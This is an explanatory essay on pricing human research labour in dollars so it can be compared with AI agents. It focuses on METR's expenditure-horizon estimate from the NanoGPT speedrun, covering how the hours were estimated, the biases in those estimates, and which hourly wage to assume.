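# Pricing human research labour in dollars: wage-based estimates, their errors, and comparisons with AI agents

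## Why forecasters put a dollar price on research labour

The research labour cost of a result is the hours people worked to get it, multiplied by a price per hour. Forecasters of AI progress need this figure because AI companies now hand part of their research to agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the output and continue without a person at each step. How fast AI improves depends partly on how much research agents can do and at what cost. Suppose an agent spends $5,000 and makes a training program 2% faster. That result is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of what the same speedup would have cost with people doing the work.

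A laboratory with money to spend on a research problem wants to know whether people or agents will get it further. The usual evidence on AI and research productivity does not show which. *Expenditure Horizon*, a July 2026 post by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviews that evidence. For instance, Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in merged lines of code with its Mythos Preview model, but lines of code are hard to translate into research progress. Most benchmarks of AI research either lack a human baseline or have one only for a fixed 8 or 40 hours of work. METR proposed instead to price both human and agent work in dollars and compare how much progress the money buys from each.

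### Why hours do not settle it

Human hours are an uneven scale of task difficulty for AI, although they seem the natural unit and METR's best-known measure uses them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time people need goes from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

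The time horizon also leaves out the cost of running the agent. This cost matters little if the agent stops improving long before it costs as much as a person, but a good deal if it is still making progress at that level of spending, as METR points out in the July post.

An agent's running time is not much help in measuring how much research labour it does. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR does not report exact times because they vary so much with the setup and the company running the model. One person can also run many agents at once. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one "agent workday". The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported that OpenAI's researchers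 had gone from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per person per day, but this doesn't mean that each agent workday is worth a day of a researcher's work.

Counting the hours a person or an agent works also leaves out the resources used for experiments. Testing an idea about how to train a model requires training one on graphics processors (GPUs), and two researchers who each work a ten-hour day may use very different amounts of GPU time. In METR's own agent runs, experiments made up roughly 70–90% of most bills.

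A dollar figure can include all of this, and METR gives two reasons for preferring it. First, a laboratory choosing between human and agent labour weighs the returns to its spending. Second, dollar amounts reflect the different wages that different tasks command, as well as the cost of experiment compute, which is a substantial share of the total in frontier research. In a later survey of capability metrics, METR adds that the spending figure should ideally include every cost, which means experiments as well as human time or running the AI model.

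Dividing a dollar cost by a wage converts it back into hours. METR thinks this figure is worth reporting but concedes that it is somewhat awkward when experiments are a large part of the spending. For example, a project with 20 hours of work at $150 an hour and $3,000 of GPU rental costs $6,000, which converts to 40 hours, although people worked only 20. If the price of GPU rental doubled, the project would convert to 60 hours with no change in the work done.

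A dollar price also leaves out calendar time, which a laboratory in a hurry may care about more than money. METR notes that an analyst would have to convert calendar time to dollars or hold it fixed. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's time measure, raises a deeper doubt about whether difficulties such as discovering the laws of electromagnetism can be measured in any common unit of time. The same doubt applies to a price calculated by multiplying hours by a wage. The objection has much less force for METR's method, which is limited to problems where progress is already measured as a number, such as the speed of a program.

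### The curves and where they cross

An *expenditure curve* gives the improvement achieved with a budget of x dollars, written s_H(x) for people and s_A(x) for an agent. Improvements are in compound percent, meaning that each 1% is measured against the level already reached, so successive gains multiply.

The *human cost rate*, c, is the dollar cost of the human effort needed for each further 1% of improvement. If c stays constant, the human curve is a straight line, s_H(x) = x/c. METR uses a straight line as a local approximation and expects the cost of each further 1% to rise over a wide enough range.

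Agent curves usually bend, with the first dollars buying more than the later ones. *Elasticity*, ε, describes the bend. It is the percentage rise in the agent's improvement when its spending rises by 1%:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d\ln s_A(x)}{d\ln x}$$

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the budget doubles the gain. Below 1, returns diminish.

The *expenditure horizon*, x*, is the budget at which the agent and the human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR's survey defines the horizon as the largest common budget (strictly, the supremum) at which the agent matches or beats people, sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}.

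Suppose people cost $1,000 for each 1% improvement, while an agent achieves a 2% improvement with its first $1,000. If the agent's improvement has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to spending, doubling it takes four times the money.

| Budget | People alone | Agent alone | $1,000 on the agent, the rest on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| $9,000 | 9% | 6% | 10% |

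The horizon is $4,000, but a laboratory should switch from the agent to people after the first $1,000. The last column shows that beyond that point, another dollar spent on the agent buys no more than a dollar spent on human labour. The column assumes that each 1% still costs $1,000 in human labour after the agent has finished.

That assumption, and the bend in the agent's curve, both have a rationale in Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply and quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person can reach all of them. If the agent can find a share λ of the improvements, the share still unpicked is

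$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where x_H and x_A are the sums spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds what is left. Agent spending appears only in the first term. Once the low apples are gone, further money for the agent does nothing, and a second run of the same agent will not repeat the gain of the first. People go on removing the same proportion of whatever remains. The cheapest plan in the model is to pay for the agent up to a fixed amount and put everything after that into people.

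Experiments have also shown the crossing pattern, though with old models. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research tasks. All the agents beat the experts with two hours each, but the experts gained more from longer budgets. The pattern may not last. If an agent does better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

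### The NanoGPT speedrun

Drawing a human curve for a real problem requires knowing what people achieved and roughly how much work it took. AI companies hold the best evidence but publish little of it, so METR's pricing exercise of July 2026 used a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic later gave METR access to internal material for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

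Contestants try to train a small language model to a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It is measured here on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text. Contestants can change nearly everything else, including the model's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts its parameters during training, and the low-level code that runs on the GPUs. Each time somebody beats the best time, the new code becomes a record and is published with its changes and usually an explanation of the idea.

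Between May 2024 and April 2026, the contest produced 82 records, and training time fell from about 45 minutes to under 2, a speedup of roughly 33 times. Ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* mentions that the contributors were volunteers, which makes it harder to say what their time cost.

The contest suits this purpose because it has a single score, progress has been fairly regular, and a training run takes two minutes, although timings are noisy enough that a claimed record needs many runs. Some of the work has also been useful elsewhere. One early record introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. But the type of work has changed over time. In an earlier note, METR classified the first 77 records and found that the first 20 mostly imported or adapted known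 techniques, with Muon the only invention among them, while a third of the later ones were new ideas. An hour spent adapting a known technique doesn't produce the same speedup as an hour spent inventing one, so the human cost rate depends on which part of the contest's history one measures.

The same note lists reasons for caution. The model has 124 million parameters, and what speeds up its training may not help a model with 100 billion. Training of this kind is only one part of AI research. The record also leaves out the ideas that failed, which are part of the cost of research.

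From this history, METR estimated that human research costs about $2,500 per 1% improvement. Measured against that rate, six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs on a related contest for optimisers by 18 models, several of them newer than METR's six.

### The estimate and the two ways to reach it

The standard estimate has three ingredients:

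**cost of a result = (hours × price per hour) + compute**

The human cost rate is the total cost of labour and GPU time divided by the percentage gained. If a 4% speedup took 30 hours of work at $100 an hour and $1,000 of GPU time, it cost $4,000, or $1,000 per 1%.

An analyst can estimate a project's cost from the bottom up by finding out who worked on it and for how long, pricing their hours, and adding the cost of experiments. METR did this for the speedrun, which had no payroll to consult, but it priced only the hours and left out the contributors' spending on GPUs, which it judged modest. This method misses work that nobody recorded, such as abandoned attempts and idle thinking, which makes the estimate too low.

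Alternatively, an analyst can start with a laboratory's budget and divide what it spends on salaries and compute by the progress it makes. METR says the simplest way to estimate the returns to labour is to ask people for roughly these figures. The total automatically includes failed projects, but it also includes a lot of spending that may be unrelated to the improvement in question, so the analyst has to decide how much to count.

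### Cost, opportunity cost and value

The price of a researcher's time can mean three amounts. The first is what an employer pays for it, including salary, equity, benefits, payroll taxes and overhead. The second is the opportunity cost, meaning what the researcher could have earned elsewhere. The third is what the result is worth to whoever uses it.

In the speedrun, what an employer pays for labour can differ from what the worker gives up to provide it. A volunteer who spends 20 hours on a record costs an employer nothing, but if she could have earned $200 an hour doing other work, she gave up $4,000. METR instead applies one assumed wage to everybody, on the principle that the ideal figure is the market price of the people who would ordinarily work on such a problem. That price is the relevant one for a laboratory that would have to hire them.

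The value of a research result can be far from the cost of the labour that produced it. Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that found a better rule for scheduling jobs and so recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. However long such a rule took to find, a 0.7% saving is worth $70 million a year to a firm that spends $10 billion a year on computing, and a few dollars to a hobbyist with a single GPU.

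The same distinction applies to agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the growth in use. Both value the usage at list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay. OpenAI's own cost is the cost of running the machines, plus any sales it gives up by using them itself. To estimate the agents' value, OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade to keep them for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents' employer sells the product, but the answers suggest a benefit that a usage bill would not show.

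Calculating an expenditure horizon requires only costs. At the crossing point, people and the agent have produced the same improvement, so its value doesn't affect the comparison. Value matters when a laboratory decides whether to buy the improvement at all. METR suggests that an agent's gains represent substantial value if people would find them expensive to match, which is true for a laboratory that would otherwise have paid people to do the work. But if nobody would have paid $2,500 for another 1% improvement, an agent that delivers it for $1,000 has not saved anyone $1,500.

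## Counting the hours behind a research result

Nobody kept timesheets for the NanoGPT speedrun, so anyone pricing a record has to estimate the hours that went into it. An analyst can ask the contributors, have a language model estimate the hours from the code, infer them from timestamps, or hire experts and time them on a similar task. METR used interviews and a language model.

### Asking the contributors

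METR interviewed two contributors who had together set about 30% of the records. It asked them to estimate the hours they had spent on each of six records, with a range, and to describe how they had spent that time. Dividing the hours by the percentage speedup gives the labour needed for each 1% of speedup.

| Record | Speedup | Hours (range) | Hours per 1% | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
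| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 | Looking for a hypothesis, mostly failed ideas |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 | Tuning a technique from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 | Tuning a one-line change |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 | Reading papers and running experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 | Reworking an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 (105–207) | 14 | |

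The number of hours per 1% varies more than tenfold across the six records, but the average stays between 13 and 17 hours when any one record is left out. The average would be 11 hours if every true figure lay at the bottom of its range, and 21 hours if every one lay at the top.

Interviews are especially useful because people can report work that produced no result. The contributor behind record 34 spent about 20 hours studying the validation data and the model's attention heads before he had a hypothesis, and then needed only three to five hours of tuning. Both contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

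The speedrun contributors were also relying on memory. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), researchers compared AI-assisted work with their own recollection of how long similar work had taken by hand. They warned that the recollections might be too high, and claimed only a rough order of magnitude for the saving. Assessing their own AI-assisted work may also have biased their memories. The speedrun contributors weren't making that kind of comparison, but METR had no independent record of their hours to check against either. METR also spoke to only two of the 38 contributors, and people who set many records may need fewer hours for each one than others.

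### Judging the work from the code

To cover the other records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind each one. METR gave this "LLM judge" the code changes, commit message, discussion and timing logs, and asked how long a single experienced engineer would take to get from the previous record to the new one, with separate estimates for research, implementation and experiments. The prompt included examples for scale, from half an hour for changing one number, such as a learning rate, to 35 hours or more for inventing something genuinely new. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%.

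Someone who reads working code can easily underrate how hard the solution was to find, which is known as *hindsight bias*. METR included a long warning about this in the judge's prompt, adding that a five-line change might represent weeks of work, but the estimates were still low. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments for record 46, which ended in a fairly small patch, while the judge's estimate was about 7 hours. Across the six records, the judge's total was roughly 90 hours against the contributors' 142, and the two sets of figures correlated only weakly across records.

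*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set a later record in May 2026 by taking about 0.6 seconds off a training time of roughly 82 seconds. They tried new optimisers, attention mechanisms and training schedules in a couple of dozen branches of the code, and most of these changes made things worse. The change that worked was about 15 lines long. A judge who saw only those lines could not count the failed branches.

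METR checked the judge's consistency by comparing its estimates for whole records with the sums of its estimates for the separate commits in each, and found a correlation of 0.88. This only shows that the model gives similar answers to similar questions. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports tests of both consistency and accuracy. When Anthropic reworded its prompt, Claude's time estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with the originals on a logarithmic scale. On 1,000 software tasks with tracked hours, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, far less than METR's judge had, so the comparison is somewhat harsh, but it is still a good reason not to assume that consistent estimates are accurate.

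LLM judges can also overestimate. In a February 2026 analysis of its own staff's coding sessions, METR (2026) used a different judge to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, but most were too high. That judge read summaries of whole sessions, including steps that a person working alone would have skipped, whereas the speedrun judge read mostly finished work. A correction worked out for one judge therefore can't be applied to another.

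### Time records and timed experts

An analyst who estimates hours from time-stamped records has to guess what people were doing between the stamps. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) derives the effort behind a software project from 373 commits spread over 29 days. Counting any gap of more than three hours as a break gives 137 hours of active work, while a two-hour cutoff gives 106 and a four-hour cutoff gives 162. The paper describes the method as insensitive to the exact threshold, although the highest figure is about 50% higher than the lowest. Coding agents that ran around the clock also did much of the work, so these are not hours of human labour.

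Estimating hours from logs of what people typed to an agent requires more assumptions. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) uses 483 messages to estimate the human hours spent on a coding competition and some later work. The total is 6.8, 24 or 60 hours, depending on how fast people are assumed to read the agent's replies and how much of them they read. Some replies are missing from the logs, and raising the assumed reading time for each from zero to five minutes raises the middle estimate from 20 to 36 hours. All of these totals leave out most of the thinking and reading people did away from the logged tools.

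People can log their own hours, but this has become harder too. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had open-source developers record how long their tasks took with and without AI. Some developers who used agents struggled to say how long they had spent on a task, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

Timing experts under observation avoids most of these problems, and METR does this for its time-horizon tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that it leaves failed attempts out of the time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would make the tasks look longer. Timing top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would make them look shorter, because these engineers would be faster than the professionals METR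 hired. Most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts.

METR also averages the times of successful attempts with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. The gap is similar for the six speedrun records, which have a geometric mean of 20 hours and an arithmetic mean of 24. The arithmetic mean is the right one for estimating a price, because a budget has to cover slow projects as well as quick ones.

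Once the code for a speedrun record is public, nobody can time an expert discovering the same idea independently. A researcher could instead pay experts to look for the next improvement, but if each success takes about 24 hours and many attempts fail, a decent sample would be expensive.

### From 10 hours to 16

METR multiplied the judge's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the contributors' total hours to the judge's total for the six records. This raises the estimate from 10 hours per 1% to about 16. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, 16 hours costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

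METR used a bootstrap to estimate how much the factor depends on which records it happened to ask about. It drew six records at random from the six, allowing repeats, recalculated the factor, and repeated this many times. The resulting 95% interval for the factor is 1.07 to 2.62, or 10.7 to 26.2 hours per 1%. This interval understates the total uncertainty, because resampling the same six answers cannot detect whether both contributors misremembered or were unusually quick.

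The 16-hour figure is also not independent confirmation of the 14 hours from the interviews, because the correction forces the judge's total to equal the contributors' total on those six records. The judge adds only a comparison between the six and the rest of the contest, which it estimates took slightly more time per 1%.

The contest's overall total offers a check on the arithmetic. METR's corrected estimate for all 82 records is about 1,650 hours. Roughly a fifth of this had gone by record 19, in January 2025, which leaves about 1,320 hours for the later records. Those records cut training time by 57%. The number of successive 1% cuts that add up to 57% is

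$$\frac{\ln(1-0.57)}{\ln(1-0.01)} \approx 84$$

and 1,320 hours divided by 84 is about 16 hours per compound percent.

Dividing by 57 instead gives 23 hours for each percentage point of the starting time. One could also measure the same work by the gain in speed. A 57% cut in time makes training 2.3 times as fast, a gain of 133%, so each 1% took only 10 hours. METR sometimes writes "percentage-point" for its unit, but only compound percent gives 16 hours, and an agent's improvements have to be in the same unit to be compared with the human ones. The students' 0.6 seconds, for instance, was 0.7% of the current time but only about a third of 1% of the roughly three minutes that training took in early 2025.

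### Work that the count misses

The interviews only partly correct for *survivorship bias*, the absence of failed ideas from the contest's history. Contributors describe the failures they connect with a particular record, but not the projects that led nowhere. The contributor responsible for most of the progress in the summer and autumn of 2025 wrote, in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, that the best way to have a good idea is to have 20 bad ones first and learn from them. An analyst who asks about the good idea may not hear about all 20 bad ones.

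Some people presumably tried and never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that a few contributors account for most of the speedup, though it accepts that leaving others out makes its estimate too low. The reassurance seems limited, because the concentration of success among contributors is weak evidence of how many others failed. If 50 people had each spent 20 hours on the later part of the contest without a result, their 1,000 hours would raise the labour required from 16 to about 28 hours per 1%. A laboratory could avoid paying for those hours if it could hire the proven contributors, but might have to pay for them if it couldn't tell in advance who would succeed.

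Background thinking may be the largest omission. One of METR's two interviewees, who had set 18 records, estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them with other contributors. He regarded this time as spread across all his records, or about 28 hours each. The six records covered in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so adding the background time would more than double that figure, to about 52 hours. METR's main text mentions one contributor who spent "several days across a year" in this way. If this is the same person, that is hard to reconcile with 500 hours, which is more than 60 eight-hour days.

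An analyst who leaves out all 500 hours will get a price too low to run a research team, because companies also pay researchers for the time they spend thinking and talking about their work. Counting every hour may overstate the labour behind his own records, though, since casual conversation is less intensive than debugging and some of his ideas will have helped other people's records.

Three of the six records clearly came from outside literature, and the true effort would be much larger if it included the work behind those papers. How much of that work to add depends on the purpose. An estimate of what it cost the world to make training faster should include a share of it, but not all, since a published technique serves many users. The work probably shouldn't be counted when comparing people with an agent, because the agent can draw on the same literature. Counting it only on the human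 side would make the agent look cheaper than it is.

### Hours that may not belong

Time spent learning can inflate the count. The contributor with 18 records needed about 70 hours for his first one, mostly to learn the NanoGPT code and the submission process. None of the six records in the interviews took nearly that long, so this time is not in the 142 hours, but a total based on a newcomer's whole timesheet would include it. Spread over 18 records, it comes to about four hours each. An employer pays for this learning once per person, so an analyst who wants the cost of the next 1% from an experienced team should leave it out.

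Reading can also serve more than one purpose. The 40 hours for record 46 included going through nearly every relevant paper on the Muon optimiser for a blog post the contributor was writing, so some of that time went towards the blog post.

Waiting is harder to separate from work. Both contributors did most of their experiments on a single GPU. If a training run takes two minutes on eight GPUs and the time scales in proportion, it takes 16 minutes on one, and 30 runs fill an eight-hour day. A contributor who remembers "a couple of days of tuning" may have spent much of that time doing something else. METR told the judge not to count training time, but the published interview questions contain no such instruction. Part of the 1.58 correction could therefore be waiting that the contributors included rather than work the judge overlooked.

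Some of the hours were also recreation. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was written by someone who worked outside AI and tinkered with language models in his free time. He valued the contest for its quick feedback because he had no colleagues or teachers in the field. A hobbyist may spend a week on an odd idea because it is interesting, when an employee would have dropped it after a day. But a few of these ideas lead to records, so an employer might not get the same progress from fewer hours.

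Where figures are available, these items are smaller than the omissions. Four hours of learning per record offsets little of the 28 hours of background thinking. METR also thinks its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

### AI help inside the human hours

The 16-hour figure is supposed to measure *human* research time, but by 2025 many programmers were working with AI. The Yale students took some of their ideas from research sessions with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR notes that the official history credits four records from late 2025 to early 2026 jointly to a person and an AI agent. For those four, the judge estimated the hours an engineer would have needed, which may be unrelated to the hours anyone worked.

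The interviews have the opposite problem, because they give the hours people actually spent with whatever help they had. METR's published questions cover GPUs, papers and the internet, but not AI assistants specifically. If AI shortened the work, it would have taken more than 16 hours without AI.

Estimates of the saving differ widely. METR's productivity experiment, which began in August 2025, covers roughly the period of the six records. Developers who had taken part in an earlier study finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited developers finished 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, since many developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a much bigger difference on short programming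 tasks. Participants took about 15 minutes on average with a language model and 25 without one, and a statistical model of the results estimates that working without one took 91% longer.

If contributors had AI help throughout, the unaided time per 1% would be about 17 hours assuming AI saved 4% of their time, 20 hours assuming it saved 18%, and 31 hours assuming it saved as much as it did on short tasks. The last figure is surely too high for the speedrun, because writing code took little of the time in most of the six records, and a tool that halves the time needed to write a short program doesn't halve the time needed to think of 30 ideas and find that most of them fail.

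An analyst may prefer not to adjust the hours for AI help. A company choosing between its researchers and an autonomous agent would let the researchers use their usual tools, so their assisted hours are the relevant ones. But an estimate based on assisted hours will go out of date as the tools improve.

### Why imported ideas look cheap

In METR's classification of the records, an *imported* idea directly applies a technique from a paper or software library, an *adapted* one modifies it significantly, and an *invented* one originated in the speedrun. By the judge's estimates, an imported idea takes about 2 hours per 1%, and an invented one takes about eight times as long.

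Part of the difference is real, because somebody else has already done the hard work behind an import. Record 12 gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released programming tool for handling attention patterns efficiently. The tool is sophisticated, but the contributor mostly had to switch to it. Imports also came early, when large gains were still available, so a comparison of hours per 1% mixes the effect of an idea's source with the effect of the contest's stage. Of the 31-fold speedup up to March 2026, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for just over half of the progress and inventions for about a seventh.

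METR's prompt also created some of the gap. In it, METR told the judge that invented techniques require more exploration than imported ones, and reserved the highest band of the scale, 35 hours or more, for genuinely novel work. A judge that follows those instructions will report longer times for inventions even if they did not take longer.

The interviews show no such gap. The three records inspired by outside literature took 61 hours for 3.6%, or 17 hours per 1%. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2%, or 13 hours per 1%. Six records are too few to establish that imports take no less time, especially as METR's classification counts only one of them as imported and two as adapted. But they suggest that by late 2025 the easy imports had already been made, and getting a published technique to work in heavily optimised code had become a project in itself. Record 38, a port from a paper, took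 the most hours per 1% of the six.

The eightfold ratio is therefore a poor basis for pricing a new idea, and is more useful as a reason not to average over the whole contest. For the records before record 19, METR's estimate is about $200 per 1%, or less than an hour and a half of work, so including them would make later research look much cheaper than it was.

### Whether each 1% keeps costing the same

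Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. A model of research by the economist Charles Jones, from 1995, expresses this as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

where A is the level of efficiency (here, training speed), the left-hand side is its proportional rate of growth, R is the amount of research effort and β describes how quickly progress gets harder. Rearranging the equation shows that the effort needed for another 1% is proportional to A^β. Each doubling of speed multiplies the cost of 1% by 2^β. With β = 1 the cost doubles, and with β = 0 it stays the same.

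METR found that the labour cost of each 1% improvement stayed roughly constant as training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. This implies a β close to 0, which surprised METR.

The public timings give good evidence for half of this result, that the average record has produced roughly the same proportional speedup throughout. The other half, that the average record has taken roughly the same number of hours, depends mostly on the judge's estimates. These varied by about 8 hours either side of 13, so the judge was not simply repeating one answer. They also showed no trend, even though METR had told the judge that the code grew more complicated over time, which should have pushed the later estimates up. Neither of the two contributors felt that a record took less time than before, since the remaining ideas had become harder to find even as their tools and intuition improved.

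However, LLM judges may be bad at detecting this kind of trend. In the software tasks that Anthropic studied, Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. If later speedrun records took longer, a judge with this tendency would understate the increase. Averaging over more records would not help, because the error is in the same direction each time.

Uncounted work could also hide a trend. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. METR's method assigns hours only to successful records, so if people were trying and failing during those six months, it leaves out their work. Improving AI tools could hide a trend too. If the tools improved as the problems became harder, human hours per 1% could stay level even with β well above 0.

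The students' record offers a rough test from just after the period METR studied. At 16 hours per 1%, their 0.7% would have taken about 12 hours, or half an hour for each of two dozen branches. They don't report their hours, but half an hour seems very little for coding an idea, testing it and in many cases repeating the test eight times. They were newcomers, and this is a single record, so it can't show that the hours needed per 1% have risen. But it fits poorly with the idea that another 1% still takes no more hours than the average since early 2025.

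METR's agents started from record 78 and gained at most about 1.5%, so the comparison only requires the hours needed per 1% gain to stay constant over that small range. The larger risk is that the average since record 19 doesn't match the hours needed at record 78. Suppose the hours needed for a 1% gain rose by half with each doubling of speed, which corresponds to a β of about 0.58. If the average over the whole stretch was 16 hours, a 1% gain would take about 20 hours by the end.

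## Choosing a price for an hour of research

METR prices every hour of human work on the speedrun at $150. It gets this figure by dividing a salary of $300,000 a year, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher, by 2,000 hours. At that price, the 16 hours of labour behind each 1% improvement cost $2,400, or $2,500 after rounding, and the 1,650 hours behind all 82 records cost about $250,000.

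The human cost rate is proportional to the hourly price, so doubling the price doubles the cost of 1%. METR says the value of people's time is an especially uncertain part of its estimate. The $150 also excludes benefits and equity.

### Rates in other comparisons

In METR's time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues assumed $143.61 an hour. They divided the average salary of a Google engineer at grade L4 by 2,000 hours, which implies a salary of about $287,000.

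The philosopher Toby Ord used a lower figure in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), putting a human software engineer at $120 an hour "at best". He found the lowest hourly rate that touched the human curve on a METR chart of task length against cost. The figure is weak independent evidence about pay, because the human costs in the chart were METR's own.

Official wage statistics give a much lower price. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations and priced each task at the median US wage for its occupation. For a set of 220 tasks, they report an average of 404 minutes and $361 per task, or about $54 an hour, but their appendix gives averages of 9.5 hours and $398 for the same set, or about $42 an hour. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience, and Patwardhan, Dias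 and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such people cost.

A median also doesn't reflect how far the highest salaries are above the middle. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which prices tasks in a similar way, finds that switching from median to mean wages raises its estimate of the value AI produces per unit of energy. As with hours, the mean is better for a budget.

| Source | Price per hour | Basis | Cost of 16 hours |
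|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | $143.61 | Average salary of a Google L4 engineer over 2,000 hours | $2,300 |
| Ord | $120 | Lowest hourly rate on METR's human cost curve | $1,900 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | $54 (or $42) | Median US wages across 44 occupations | $900 (or $700) |
| METR, July 2026 | $150 | Salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher | $2,400 |

Three of the four rates are close together, but all three come from METR or its data. The GDPval rate is for ordinary professional work, and no AI laboratory could hire a researcher at that rate. None of the four explicitly includes benefits or equity.

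### Salary or the full cost of employment

An employer pays for benefits as well as salary. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), the average full-time worker in US private industry cost $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026. Wages and salaries were $36.97 of this, and benefits were $17.03, or 31.5%. For all private industry workers, including part-timers, benefits made up 30.0% of the cost.

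The 31.5% benefits share is a percentage of total compensation, not of salary. Benefits of $17.03 are 46% of wages of $36.97, so the right multiplier for converting salary to total compensation is 1.46, not 1.315.

The multiplier applies to pay per *paid* hour, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures cost per hour *worked* and counts paid leave, at $4.40 an hour, as a benefit. A full-time year of 52 weeks has 2,080 paid hours, so a $300,000 salary is $144 per paid hour. Multiplying by 1.46 gives $211 per hour worked, and 1% then costs about $3,400. Multiplying METR's $150 by 1.46 would give $219, but this counts two weeks of leave twice, since METR's 2,000 hours already exclude them.

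Even $211 an hour may be too high if it covers only salary and benefits. Benefits tend to be a smaller fraction of a high salary, because health insurance costs an employer roughly the same for a researcher as for a clerk, and Social Security tax applies only to pay below a ceiling well under $300,000. If benefits other than leave cost a flat $50,000 a year, the researcher would cost $350,000 for about 1,860 hours of work, or $188 an hour, and 1% would cost about $3,000.

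These figures still leave out overhead, such as offices, recruiters, managers and laptops. To estimate what it saves by not hiring someone, a laboratory should include the overhead that grows with headcount and leave out overhead it would pay anyway, such as the chief executive's salary.

### Cash or cash and equity

At frontier laboratories, equity can be worth more than salary. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or $750 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. The same article mentions an advertisement for a "Head of Preparedness" at $555,000 a year plus equity. The salary alone is about $278 an hour, nearly twice METR's rate, although this was a senior post.

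The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are more detailed. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people. Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) attributes about £87 million of this to wages and £168 million to share awards. At $1.33 to the pound, the average employee cost about $3.1 million, or roughly $1,560 an hour over 2,000 hours. Sixteen hours at that rate would cost about $25,000, ten times METR's estimate.

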